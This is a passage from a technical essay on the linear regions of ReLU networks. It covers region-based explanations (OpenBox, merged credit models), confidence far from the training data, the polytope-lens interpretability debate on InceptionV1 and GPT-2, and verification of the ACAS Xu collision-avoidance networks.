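3. Multiply the weight matrices together, with zeros for the units that are off. This again turns f into x₁ + x₂, so the output is x₁ + x₂ − ¼.
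4. Write down one inequality for each unit: x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ > ¼. Together they describe a triangle with one corner cut off.

Some inequalities may be redundant. At (0.1, 0.1) the top unit is off, which requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ ¼ and therefore already implies the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. OpenBox removes such redundant conditions.

A classifier has one output score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Softmax is smooth, but the scores are affine within a region, so the network is an ordinary logistic regression there, the standard linear classifier. Its coefficients measure how much each input feature raises or lowers the score of a class, and the region's inequalities determine which other inputs have the same explanation. To cover a dataset, OpenBox repeats the four steps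 for every training example and stores each region once.

Chu and colleagues tried this on 20,000 points in the plane and on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of clothing. They trained a second version of each network with constraints that kept the weights non-negative and mostly zero.

| Data | Hidden units | Conceivable patterns | Regions found | Regions found with constraints |
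|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

To test exactness, they compared each method's predictions with the network's on 600 test images from each pair, because LIME was too slow for more. OpenBox matched the network on every image, but the algebra guarantees this, so the result is mainly a check on the code. LIME's simple models deviated somewhat on boots and bags, and badly on coats and pullovers. Some of the probabilities they predicted were below 0 or above 1.

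The consistency test compared each image's coefficients with those of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave identical explanations in about half the cases, because both images lay in the same region. LIME's explanations were less similar throughout. However, nothing guarantees consistency across a boundary between regions. In the three-unit network f, the coefficients are (1, 1) on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and (−1, −1) on the other, so two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of the line can have nearly identical outputs but opposite explanations.

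A person could read the coefficients in some cases but not others. When drawn as an image, the coefficients for boots and bags highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. The coefficients for coats and pullovers were cluttered until Chu and colleagues added the constraints, which brought out the collar and breast of the coat and lowered test accuracy only from 86.8% to 86.7%. But the constrained networks were barely non-linear, so explaining them was not much harder than explaining one logistic regression. A single region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers, and 7,988 of the 8,000 of boots and bags.

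The affine maps of larger networks are harder to interpret. Sattelberg and colleagues drew the maps that several MNIST networks apply to an image of a 4. The maps looked like idealised digits for a network with one layer of 128 units, but like noise for ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, even though they were equally exact for both networks.

### Merging regions to shorten the list

A bank approving a model for use needs more than one explanation at a time. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) lists the regions that contain training data, with credit risk as its main application.

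| Data | Training examples | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions with data | Share with one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric circles | 1,600 | 2 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 400 | 13 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | about 7,900 | 35 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home loans | about 6,600 | 55 | 10 | 62 | 23% |

For house prices, the last column counts only regions with a single house. For the other datasets, it also includes regions with several examples of the same class. The FICO network divides some 7,900 applicants among 7,423 regions, so at least 6,900 regions contain exactly one applicant. A list of the regions' formulas would be nearly as long as the list of applicants, so it would be a poor summary. Sudjianto and colleagues also doubt that formulas supported by so few examples are reliable, and they interpret only the larger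 regions.

Their remedy is to merge neighbouring regions with similar coefficients into groups, add small groups to the nearest large one, and fit a new linear model to the data in each group. On the home loans, this reduced 62 regions to three. The largest held 85% of the data and included both defaulters and non-defaulters. Credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value mattered most there. In the group made up mostly of defaulters, the best predictor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. In the group that mostly repaid, it was whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis.

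The merged model also predicted defaults slightly better than the network, with a test AUC of 0.839 against 0.832. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On the FICO data, merging often left only one group, so a plain logistic regression did as well as the network with 7,423 regions. On the concentric circles, where the boundary between classes is curved, merging to about nine groups lowered the average AUC from 0.917 to 0.872.

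Because merging fits new models, the three formulas for home loans no longer match the network exactly, though they describe the data well. The bank also still needs the original network to decide which group a borrower belongs to, unless it trains a small new network from the merged formulas.

Simplifying the network during training, as Chu and colleagues did with their constraints, avoids this loss. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) applied a sparsity constraint to a network for the concentric circles, which left just over ten non-trivial local models, all still exact.

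To measure how much the regions of an MNIST network differ, Sattelberg and colleagues sorted the affine maps for each digit into groups, replaced each map with its group's average, and measured the accuracy again.

| Groups per digit | One layer of 128 units | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
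| 100 | 94.3% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Inception-v3, a deep image network, does no better than guessing with one average map per digit but recovers most of its accuracy with ten. This suggests that the regions are highly redundant. But the procedure picks the group for a test image by computing the network's own map for that image, and much of the information about the digit may lie in that choice, so the result doesn't show that ten maps per digit explain the network.

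### Rewriting the network in a simpler form

Another approach keeps every region but changes the form of the description. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, prove that every deep ReLU network equals one with three hidden layers. The first layer computes which side of each boundary the input is on. The second has one unit for each region, which outputs zero only if the input is inside that region. The third holds all the affine maps and subtracts infinity times the second layer's output, which removes every map except the correct one. The weights must be infinite because an input can lie outside a region by an arbitrarily small amount, and no finite weight could magnify every such amount enough.

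The new network's width grows with the number of regions. The construction turns our three-unit example, which has seven regions and six boundary conditions, into a network of 10 + 11 + 14 = 35 units. Finding the regions is also slow. For random networks with only five or six units in each of the first two layers, the search took about 100 seconds, and the time grew exponentially with the number of units. Villani and Schoots also tried summarising each region by the smallest box around it, but they note that keeping the description this short conflicts with keeping it faithful.

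*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proves that a ReLU network can also be rewritten as a decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one unit is on, each path from root to leaf corresponds to an activation pattern, and each leaf contains the affine map for that pattern. People like decision trees because they can follow the path to a decision, but this tree tests a weighted sum of all inputs at each branching point, whereas a typical tree tests a single input, such as income.

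The tree is exactly equivalent to the network, but it helps little because it is a longer description. An MNIST network with three layers of 64 units and ten outputs has 59,210 weights and biases. A single path through its tree contains 192 tests with 785 coefficients each, or 150,720 numbers in total. The path is longer because the network computes the first layer's sums once and reuses them, while the tree writes out every later sum in terms of the pixels.

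Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, accept that their trees may be too complex to understand and instead use them to calculate how important each input feature is. Their program, RENTT, builds only the branches that training examples reach and adds others when new inputs reach them. It calculates importance from the coefficients, for one decision, a group of inputs or the whole dataset. On test problems where the correct importances were known, only RENTT reproduced them, and the errors of LIME and other common methods grew with the complexity of the problem. The most practical current use of the region formulas is as a reference for checking approximate explanations. Monke and colleagues still expect difficulties with image networks, and they point out that people disagree on what "importance" means, so a comparison may favour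 the definition its designers prefer.

### Confidence far from the data

The regions also make it possible to prove how a classifier behaves where there are no data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) follow a ray outwards from the origin. Each region is convex, so the ray cannot re-enter a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must stay in a single region beyond some distance. The network is a single affine map there, so every class score changes at a constant rate along the ray.

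If one score rises faster than all the others, its lead grows without limit and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens along almost every ray, provided no outer region gives two classes identical coefficients. Dividing all scores by a constant before softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

The network f computes exclusive or, so we can treat f − ½ as the score for "yes" and 0 as the score for "no". Along the ray through (1, 1), f equals 2 − 2t at (t, t) when t is above ½. At (10, 10) the score for "yes" is −18.5 and the probability of "no" is 99.999999%, although the four training points lie in the unit square. Along the ray through (−1, −1), all three units are off and f is 0. This is the exception in the theorem, because both classes have the same coefficients, and the probability of "no" stays at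 62%.

With tanh units, the sums in the first layer also grow along the ray, but the units' outputs level off at −1 or 1, so the scores approach fixed values. For h, the tanh version of f, the output along the ray through (1, 1) tends to 0, and the probability of "no" tends to 62%. A tanh network can still be very confident far from the data, because a score lead of 10 is enough for a probability of 99.995%, but its weights cap that probability at some value below 100%.

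This difference comes from whether the activation function is bounded, not from kinks. GELU and SiLU are smooth, but they nearly equal ReLU for large inputs, so the scores of networks that use them also grow almost linearly along most rays. The linear regions make the proof very short. The theorem is less relevant to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and a ray soon leaves the set of possible images. Hein and colleagues also show that unbounded confidence is avoidable, since in a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored examples, the class probabilities become almost equal far from the data.

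### What a region adds to a gradient

A smooth network has a gradient at every input, so its decisions can also be explained by a local linear approximation. The explanations from OpenBox are gradients because, as Sattelberg and colleagues note, the matrix of a region's affine map is the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Standard software computes the Jacobian just as easily for tanh networks. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME and logistic regression but not with the plain gradient of the scores, which would have given the same coefficients for a ReLU network. They left sigmoid and tanh networks to future work.

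OpenBox does add the list of inequalities, which gives a known set of inputs on which the explanation is exact. The distance from an input to the edge of that set is easy to find. It is the smallest result of dividing the size of each unit's weighted sum by the length of that sum's gradient. For f at (0.25, 0.25) the three results are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, so the explanation is exact for every input within 0.25 of that point.

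For a tanh network, an analyst can guarantee only that the error is small. The slope of tanh changes at a rate of at most 0.77. Given the weights of h, this limits the tangent plane's error at distance r from the input to 1.93r². The error is therefore certain to be below 0.01 only within about 0.07 of the input. This guarantee is still useful, but such limits tend to become very loose in deep networks.

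The exact set is less useful the smaller it is. In an MNIST network with 192 units, the typical distance to the nearest boundary is less than 0.01, which is smaller than a change of three brightness steps out of 256 in a single pixel. Sattelberg and colleagues found that even in simple MNIST networks, fewer than 1% of training images share a region with another. For such a network, the guarantee covers only the image itself and changes too small to see, so in practice the explanation is a gradient, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a tanh network's gradient.

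Training may enlarge the regions around the data. Özkan and Hirsch cite a finding by Humayun and colleagues that, late in training, regions move away from the data towards the boundary between classes. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies the same movement by measuring, layer by layer, how far the network's internal values are from the points where units switch.

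The training objective seems to matter as well. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) compared four ways of training a network on a two-dimensional set of points. Self-distillation, in which a network learns without labels by matching another version of itself, gave the largest regions on average. An ordinary classifier had the most regions and the most elongated ones. A long, thin region can have a large area even though every input in it is close to an edge, so we can't use average size alone to judge how far an explanation reaches.

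## Regions as units of meaning in an image classifier and GPT-2

A single region of an image network is usually too small, and its formula too complicated, to mean much to a person, but a group of neighbouring regions might. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Conjecture tested this idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier built from ReLU units, and on GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. (GPT-2 has smooth GELU units, so its regions have blurred edges.) They asked whether the regions, which they call polytopes, are the natural parts to divide a network into when trying to understand it. Their experiments are the most direct test of the fifth premise, that the pieces mean something to a person.

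### The trouble with units and directions

The simplest part to examine is a single unit. Researchers collect the images or texts that produce its largest outputs and look for what they have in common. Often these inputs fall into several unrelated groups. Black and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Such units are called polysemantic, while a unit with one meaning is called monosemantic.

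A common remedy is to look at directions rather than single units. A layer's outputs form a list of numbers, the activation vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, and it may correspond to "dog nose" even if no single unit does. On this view, the vector's direction represents the feature, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present.

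A layer can represent more features than it has units if their directions are not all at right angles. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with each other. ReLU can suppress the interference. For example, suppose one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit that adds the two and has a negative bias can switch on for a car wheel, which activates both, and stay off for a cat ear, which activates only the first.

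The predicted class can depend on the length of a layer's activation vector as well as its direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up all of a layer's activations in InceptionV1 by the same factor, the network classified a photograph of a cougar as a cheetah. The three-unit network f behaves in the same way if we treat its input as an activation vector and read f above ½ as "yes". The points (0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) all lie in one direction, but f is 0.2, 1 and 0 there, so the answers are no, yes and no. The −1 inside the third unit and the threshold of ½ cause this. In a ReLU network without any constants, scaling the activations would multiply all the class scores by the same factor and leave the prediction unchanged.

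So the direction view lacks a limit on how far one can scale a vector before its meaning changes. Black and colleagues hoped that polytopes would provide one.

### Naming regions by their codes

InceptionV1 has far too many polytopes to examine one by one, so Black and colleagues identified each by its activation pattern, written as a binary code with 1 for on and 0 for off. A code can start at any layer and cover the layers after it. It identifies a polytope in the starting layer's activation space and records the path that the activations take through the rest of the network. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues had already clustered such codes in 2015, using a small digit classifier.

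The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of digits in which they differ. In a network with one hidden layer, this equals the number of boundaries crossed by a straight line between the two inputs, as *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) explains. In deeper networks the distance can be smaller, because the line may cross the same bent boundary twice.

The codes of two polytopes that share a side normally differ in one digit. Black and colleagues argue that the two polytopes will therefore apply similar affine maps, unless the unit that switches has unusually large weights. The three-unit network is too small for this to hold. Moving from code 110 to code 111 reverses the sign of both coefficients. In a network with thousands of units, one switch usually changes the map much less.

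"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. The network can treat inputs with similar meanings alike by sending them to nearby polytopes. This amends the view that features are directions in activation space, but that view still holds within a single polytope, where the rest of the network is affine.

### Do groups of regions have one meaning?

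Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several regions that each have a single meaning. They looked for these regions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without requiring the number of groups in advance. For InceptionV1, they clustered the activation vectors at one fixed position in the image. For GPT-2 small, they took six tokens (words or parts of words) from each 1,024-token text and clustered the values of all 3,072 units in a layer.

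Most clusters had one meaning, such as a particular kind of animal, DNA strings or a particular emotional state. Clustering the codes by Hamming distance also worked. One cluster in an early layer of GPT-2 grouped "http" with "https", and later layers had clusters for decimal points, spans of time and words for groups of patients in medical trials. This works even though a code discards the size of every activation, because each digit is an inequality and thousands of inequalities together tightly constrain the activation vector.

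These clusters are weak evidence that polytopes are units of meaning, because nearby activation vectors tend to have similar meanings in any working network, smooth or not. Black and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search relies on this. They also judged the clusters' meanings by reading the examples, so their interpretations are uncertain. For example, they describe one cluster as responding to "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)".

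In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested a more demanding test, which is to record only how far each example lies along one polysemantic direction and check whether those numbers fall into groups with one meaning each. Finding such groups would be surprising, and would be strong evidence for the prediction. The paper clustered whole vectors, which can't provide evidence that strong.

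Another of the paper's experiments did compare regions with directions. Black and colleagues clustered the codes for layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Separately, they extracted 64 directions from the activations using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers by adding together a few patterns without subtracting any. They then checked which clusters lay closest to each direction. Under a strong version of their hypothesis, even these directions would cross many boundaries and change meaning along the way, so clusters with different meanings would line up with the same direction.

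The directions were instead largely monosemantic, and InceptionV1 gave the same result. Black and colleagues conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. They count their prediction as supported, but this result fits the direction view at least as well.

### Do boundaries separate meanings?

The next prediction was that a trained network places more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Images of different classes also lie further apart, so counting boundaries alone would be misleading. Black and colleagues therefore measured the density of boundaries by dividing the Hamming distance between two codes by the ordinary distance between the activation vectors.

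In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy, the density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7 on about 1,873 degrees of freedom), but Black and colleagues call it small, and they plot it on an axis that starts at 80%. The t value can be large even for a small effect because it also grows with the number of pairs. The difference grew towards the output, as they had expected, because early layers respond to lines and curves that two photographs of dogs may not share.

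They also moved gradually from one image's activations to another's. Density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed most often, but they describe this trend as relatively weak.

This is the paper's best evidence for polytopes, mainly because it compares the trained network with an untrained copy. Özkan and Hirsch found a similar contrast in the tumour classifiers they trained. Training seems to arrange boundaries partly by meaning. But the pattern appears only in averages over many pairs, so someone who finds a particular boundary between two images learns very little from it.

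### Do boundaries show where a direction stops being valid?

The last prediction was about the cougar problem. If boundaries limit how far an activation vector can be scaled before its meaning changes, the predicted class should change where the scaled vector crosses many boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled vectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 and plotted the density of boundaries alongside the class scores.

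The density peaked about halfway between the original vector and the origin. They saw this in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. When they scaled vectors up instead, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. They suggest that a large vector can move a long way even when the affine map changes little.

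A more basic reason to expect a mismatch is that the boundaries between regions need not coincide with the boundaries between predicted classes. Class scores are affine within a region, not constant, so one score can overtake another without any unit switching. Along the points (t, t), for example, the answer of the three-unit network changes at t = ¼ and t = ¾, both in the interior of a region. The only region boundary between them is at t = ½, where f is at its highest and the answer is "yes" on both sides.

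### Nanda's objection and the replies

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, including one with random weights. The existence of polytopes is therefore no evidence that they matter. The case for them requires showing that they describe what a network has learned more naturally than directions do.

Nanda also doubted that the idea suited transformers. Before each layer reads an activation vector, a transformer applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and rescales the vector to a standard length. Rescaling preserves a feature stored as a direction, but it could move the vector into a different polytope and so lose a feature stored as a polytope. The scaling factor also depends on all the other features present. Nanda thought this should push training towards storing features as directions.

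Black and colleagues agreed that this was reasonable and admitted that they had not thought much about normalisation. But they said that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For instance, if every boundary passes through the origin, each polytope is a cone, and scaling a vector up or down keeps it in the same cone. They added that each layer is still non-linear after normalisation, and that an explanation of the network has to account for that non-linearity somewhere.

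Nanda answered that the direction view doesn't assume a linear network. A non-linear layer turns meaningful directions into new meaningful directions, he said, and researchers try to explain how. He gave the example of his own analysis of a network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic.

For a single layer of GPT-2, normalisation removes the scaling problem. It maps a vector v and its multiple 3v to the same point, so the same units switch on. But adding a second feature changes the vector's direction, which can still switch units on or off. The next layer's input is also the sum of the original vector and the first layer's output. Because that output is the same for v and 3v, the two sums point in different directions. Conjecture's later post *Re-Examining LayerNorm* described both directions and polytopes as unhelpful, or even harmful, for understanding how normalisation affects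 a network's representations.

The comparison with an untrained network answers part of Nanda's first objection, because it revealed a property of polytopes that only training produces. It doesn't show that polytopes are the better description.

A commenter raised a problem that may be more serious. Suppose we want to find what photographs of sunny days have in common and use it to make a photograph of a duck sunnier. With directions, we can try adding the "sunny" direction to the activations for the duck. Clusters of polytopes offer no equally simple method, because each example belongs to exactly one cluster. Ducks in sunshine and ducks in rain need separate clusters, and twenty independent features, each either present or absent, would need more than a million.

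Black and colleagues think polytopes give the more complete description, but concede that so far it can't be broken down into features a person could understand separately. They were not sure that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. As one fix, they suggested looking for directions in the space of codes, meaning sets of units that tend to switch together, but they expected such sets to interact and did not know how to handle that.

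### Region codes since 2022

Two years later, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for meaningful regions in the activation space of language models. They took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the model's first layer, they replaced one prompt's activations with a mixture of both prompts' activations, shifted the mixture towards the other prompt in 50 steps, and recorded the output. For dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed gradually.

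Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of prompts, the jumps became sharper as models grew larger or trained for longer, and models with random weights had none. In a small model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign during a move that crossed only one border between stable regions. The researchers acknowledge that this is only indirect evidence that stable regions are much larger than polytopes, because they did not measure the size of either. They also tested only a handful of fairly small models, and did not see the same behaviour in the Gemma family. But the result fits the idea that meaning belongs to large groups of polytopes. It also suggests that most individual polytope boundaries make no noticeable difference to the output, so you could not tell from a list of polytopes where the important borders are.

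The strongest recent case for codes is *The Sign Code* by Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They trained 540 image classifiers and predicted the class of each test image using only the signs of the last hidden layer, by a vote among the training images with the nearest codes. For sufficiently wide and deep networks, the vote was about as accurate as the network itself.

Göring and colleagues then interfered with the networks directly. Reversing 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Replacing the size of every activation with a random number, while keeping the signs, left residual networks at 93–95%. Plain networks lost 32–36 percentage points with ReLU, GELU or SiLU, but only about 2 with tanh. The two tests were deliberately unequal, because the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer in the random-size test but let sign errors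 spread and cause more errors in the other. The experiment therefore shows how much accuracy the correct signs can preserve on their own, not how well a network would recover from noise.

They also penalised networks for giving images of the same class similar codes. A network with SiLU units still reached 97% accuracy on its training images of house numbers, but only about 40% on new ones. Shared codes within a class seem closely connected with generalisation.

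These results hold for SiLU, GELU and tanh as well as ReLU. Each unit has a sign whatever its activation function, so a smooth network has a code even though it has no linear regions. If codes carry meaning, that isn't an advantage specific to piecewise networks. The evidence so far comes from small image benchmarks, and a code that identifies an image's class still doesn't divide the image into understandable features.

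Other researchers read parts of a code directly. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reduces layer 11 of a transformer to the on/off states of eight units. These units were chosen because they best separate tokens that the layer treats almost linearly from tokens that need a slight non-linear correction. One eight-digit pattern was 41 times as common among tokens that need the correction, and it corresponded to function words. Another was 14 times as common among them and corresponded to subject pronouns and auxiliary verbs. These patterns are readable, but they leave out almost all of the layer's units. In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026), images of the same digit tended to have similar codes in a ReLU network with layers of 64 and 16 units.

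More often, codes now serve as a convenient measure of similarity, and nobody has to say what they mean:

- *REALM* (2026) uses activation patterns to divide inputs into a few groups and fits a simple model to each, much as Sudjianto and colleagues merged regions for credit data.
- *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses Hamming distance to cluster activation patterns and draws a box around each cluster, in order to detect inputs unlike the training data.
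- *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) compares the sets of active units behind a language model's different answers to a question. Wrong answers tended to lie at the edges of clusters and to activate far more units, which helps in picking the right answer without comparing the texts.

### Why feature dictionaries drew more attention

Most work on the parts of language models has studied directions rather than regions. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, used this method to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), such dictionaries recover largely monosemantic features, including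 abstract ones that hold across languages. The same paper adopts Black and colleagues' idea that a unit's meaning may be consistent only locally.

Researchers probably came to prefer dictionaries to clusters of polytopes because a dictionary allows several features to be active at once, so "duck" and "sunny" need one entry each. Researchers can also add or remove a feature to see what happens, and dictionaries work with any activation function. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a central finding of recent research that many high-level properties are approximately linear in activation space. Black and colleagues had already accepted that polytopes would add little if networks represented things mostly in this way. But they expected a dictionary to be necessary but insufficient, because each combination of features can switch a different set of units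 on or off.

Even the complaint about single units now looks less general. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a language model chooses between "has" and "have" after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", and finds units with recognisable grammatical roles. One of them responds just before forms of the verb "be", in any language.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) also uses regions, but of a different kind. It describes the activations of two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions in which activations typically vary around it. An activation is described by its cloud's centre and its offset within the cloud. For example, one cloud covers film genres, and its directions separate fantasy from sitcoms and detective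 stories.

On average, 96% of this description was interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because human annotators judged whether an offset placed an activation among similar examples, while a language model checked the autoencoders' features against ready-made descriptions. In a more practical test, pushing the model towards a chosen concept, moving activations towards a cloud's centre achieved about twice the median score of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third more on Llama. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

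To check whether position alone was enough, Shafran and colleagues also tried using only the centres in Gemma. They could still locate the information about which continent a city is in, but their score for locating the model's choice in multiple-choice questions fell from 80% to 39%. This is close to Black and colleagues' idea that some of the meaning is in the region and some is in directions that are valid only inside it. But these clouds follow where activations gather, not where units switch, so the method doesn't need a network with linear pieces.

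## Proving a safety property of a network

A computer can prove that a network always behaves in a certain way by working through the network's regions, often in large groups. It reports only whether the property holds, so nobody has to understand the regions.

### A collision-avoidance network

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, and then trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU units. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", for weak and strong left turns, and for weak and strong right turns. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

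These networks became the standard early test for verification, the business of proving properties of networks. One property is that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not choose "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is:

| Input | Condition |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | between 1,500 and 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the other aircraft, relative to the drone's heading | between −0.06 and 0.06 radians |
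| Heading of the other aircraft, relative to the drone's | at least 3.10 radians |
| Speed of the drone | at least 980 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | at least 960 feet per second |

The score for "clear of conflict" is y₀, and the other scores are y₁ to y₄. The property fails if some input in this range gives y₀ ≤ y₁, y₀ ≤ y₂, y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄. A verifier searches for such an input and proves the property if it can show that none exists. The property is a modest requirement, since at those speeds the aircraft would cover the distance between them in less than a second.

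### Splitting on the ReLUs

All these conditions are linear, and so is everything in the network except the ReLUs. A ReLU with weighted sum b and output a has either b ≥ 0 and a = b, or b ≤ 0 and a = 0. Choosing one of these cases for every ReLU fixes an activation pattern. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can then check whether any input with that pattern meets all the conditions.

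To check whether the earlier three-unit network f exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, a solver has to split only on the third unit, which gives two small linear programs. With that unit off, it maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. With the unit on, it maximises 2 − x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Both maxima are 1, so f never exceeds 1 on these inputs.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Most never occur. A single layer of 300 units with five inputs would have about 20 billion regions, and the property concerns only a small part of the input space. A solver that split on every unit in turn would still be impractical.

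Guy Katz and colleagues published a better method, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex method for linear programs, which moves from one candidate solution to another, repairing violated conditions. Reluplex treats b and a as separate variables, initially lets their values violate the ReLU relation, and repairs one pair at a time. It splits on a unit only if it has to keep repairing that unit's pair. Reluplex proved the property above for all 42 networks the property applied to, in a total of just under eight hours of computing. This took about 52,000 splits, or some 1,240 per network, nested at most 22 deep. Some other properties took days, and a few runs hit the time limit. Katz and colleagues described these networks as ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

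In the worst case the splitting cannot be avoided, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. It is in NP because, once we know which units are on, one linear program can check the rest. To see why it is NP-hard, take a logical formula and give each of its variables an input between 0 and 1. Requiring ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1. For a clause such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", require ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = 0, which holds exactly when at least one of the three parts is true. An input that meets all the requirements is a solution of the formula, so a fast verifier could also solve logical formulas quickly, much as with counting regions.

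### Polynomial pieces

With squared ReLUs, each choice leaves polynomial conditions instead of linear ones, so checking corners is no longer enough. To find the maximum of g, the squared version of f, on the unit square, an analyst also has to check along edges and at any zero-slope point inside a region. The maximum is again 1. For deeper networks, these checks require solving systems of high-degree polynomial equations.

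Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides whether a statement about the real numbers is true, if the statement is built from addition, multiplication, inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is". It uses quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement with an equivalent one without "for all" or "there is". For instance, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. A squared ReLU with input u and output v can be written in this language as "either u ≥ 0 and v = u², or u ≤ 0 and v = 0". So verification is decidable for any piecewise-polynomial network with rational weights, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

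*On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, by Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, gives a bound of about (md + 1)ⁿ steps for the best-known elimination method to decide whether a solution exists, given n variables and m polynomials of degree at most d. The true exponent is some constant times n. A network the size of ACAS Xu with squared ReLUs has 305 variables, counting the inputs and one output per unit, and about 900 polynomials of degree 2 or less. Even with a constant of 1, the bound is near 10⁹⁹³ steps. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't predict how long a particular network would take, but a computation of that length would be infeasible.

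The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model, lowers the theoretical upper bound on the difficulty of this problem. One result places statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y" in the counting hierarchy, a family of problem classes that need only a moderate amount of memory. Plain "there is" questions are a special case, so the result also covers polynomial networks, though it doesn't make the computation fast.

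### Tanh and Tarski's other question

The formula for tanh contains the exponential function, which Tarski's language lacks. Tarski asked whether a decision procedure would still exist if the exponential were added. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove that the answer is yes if and only if a single procedure can correctly verify every network whose activation functions are drawn from ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic ReLU, ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

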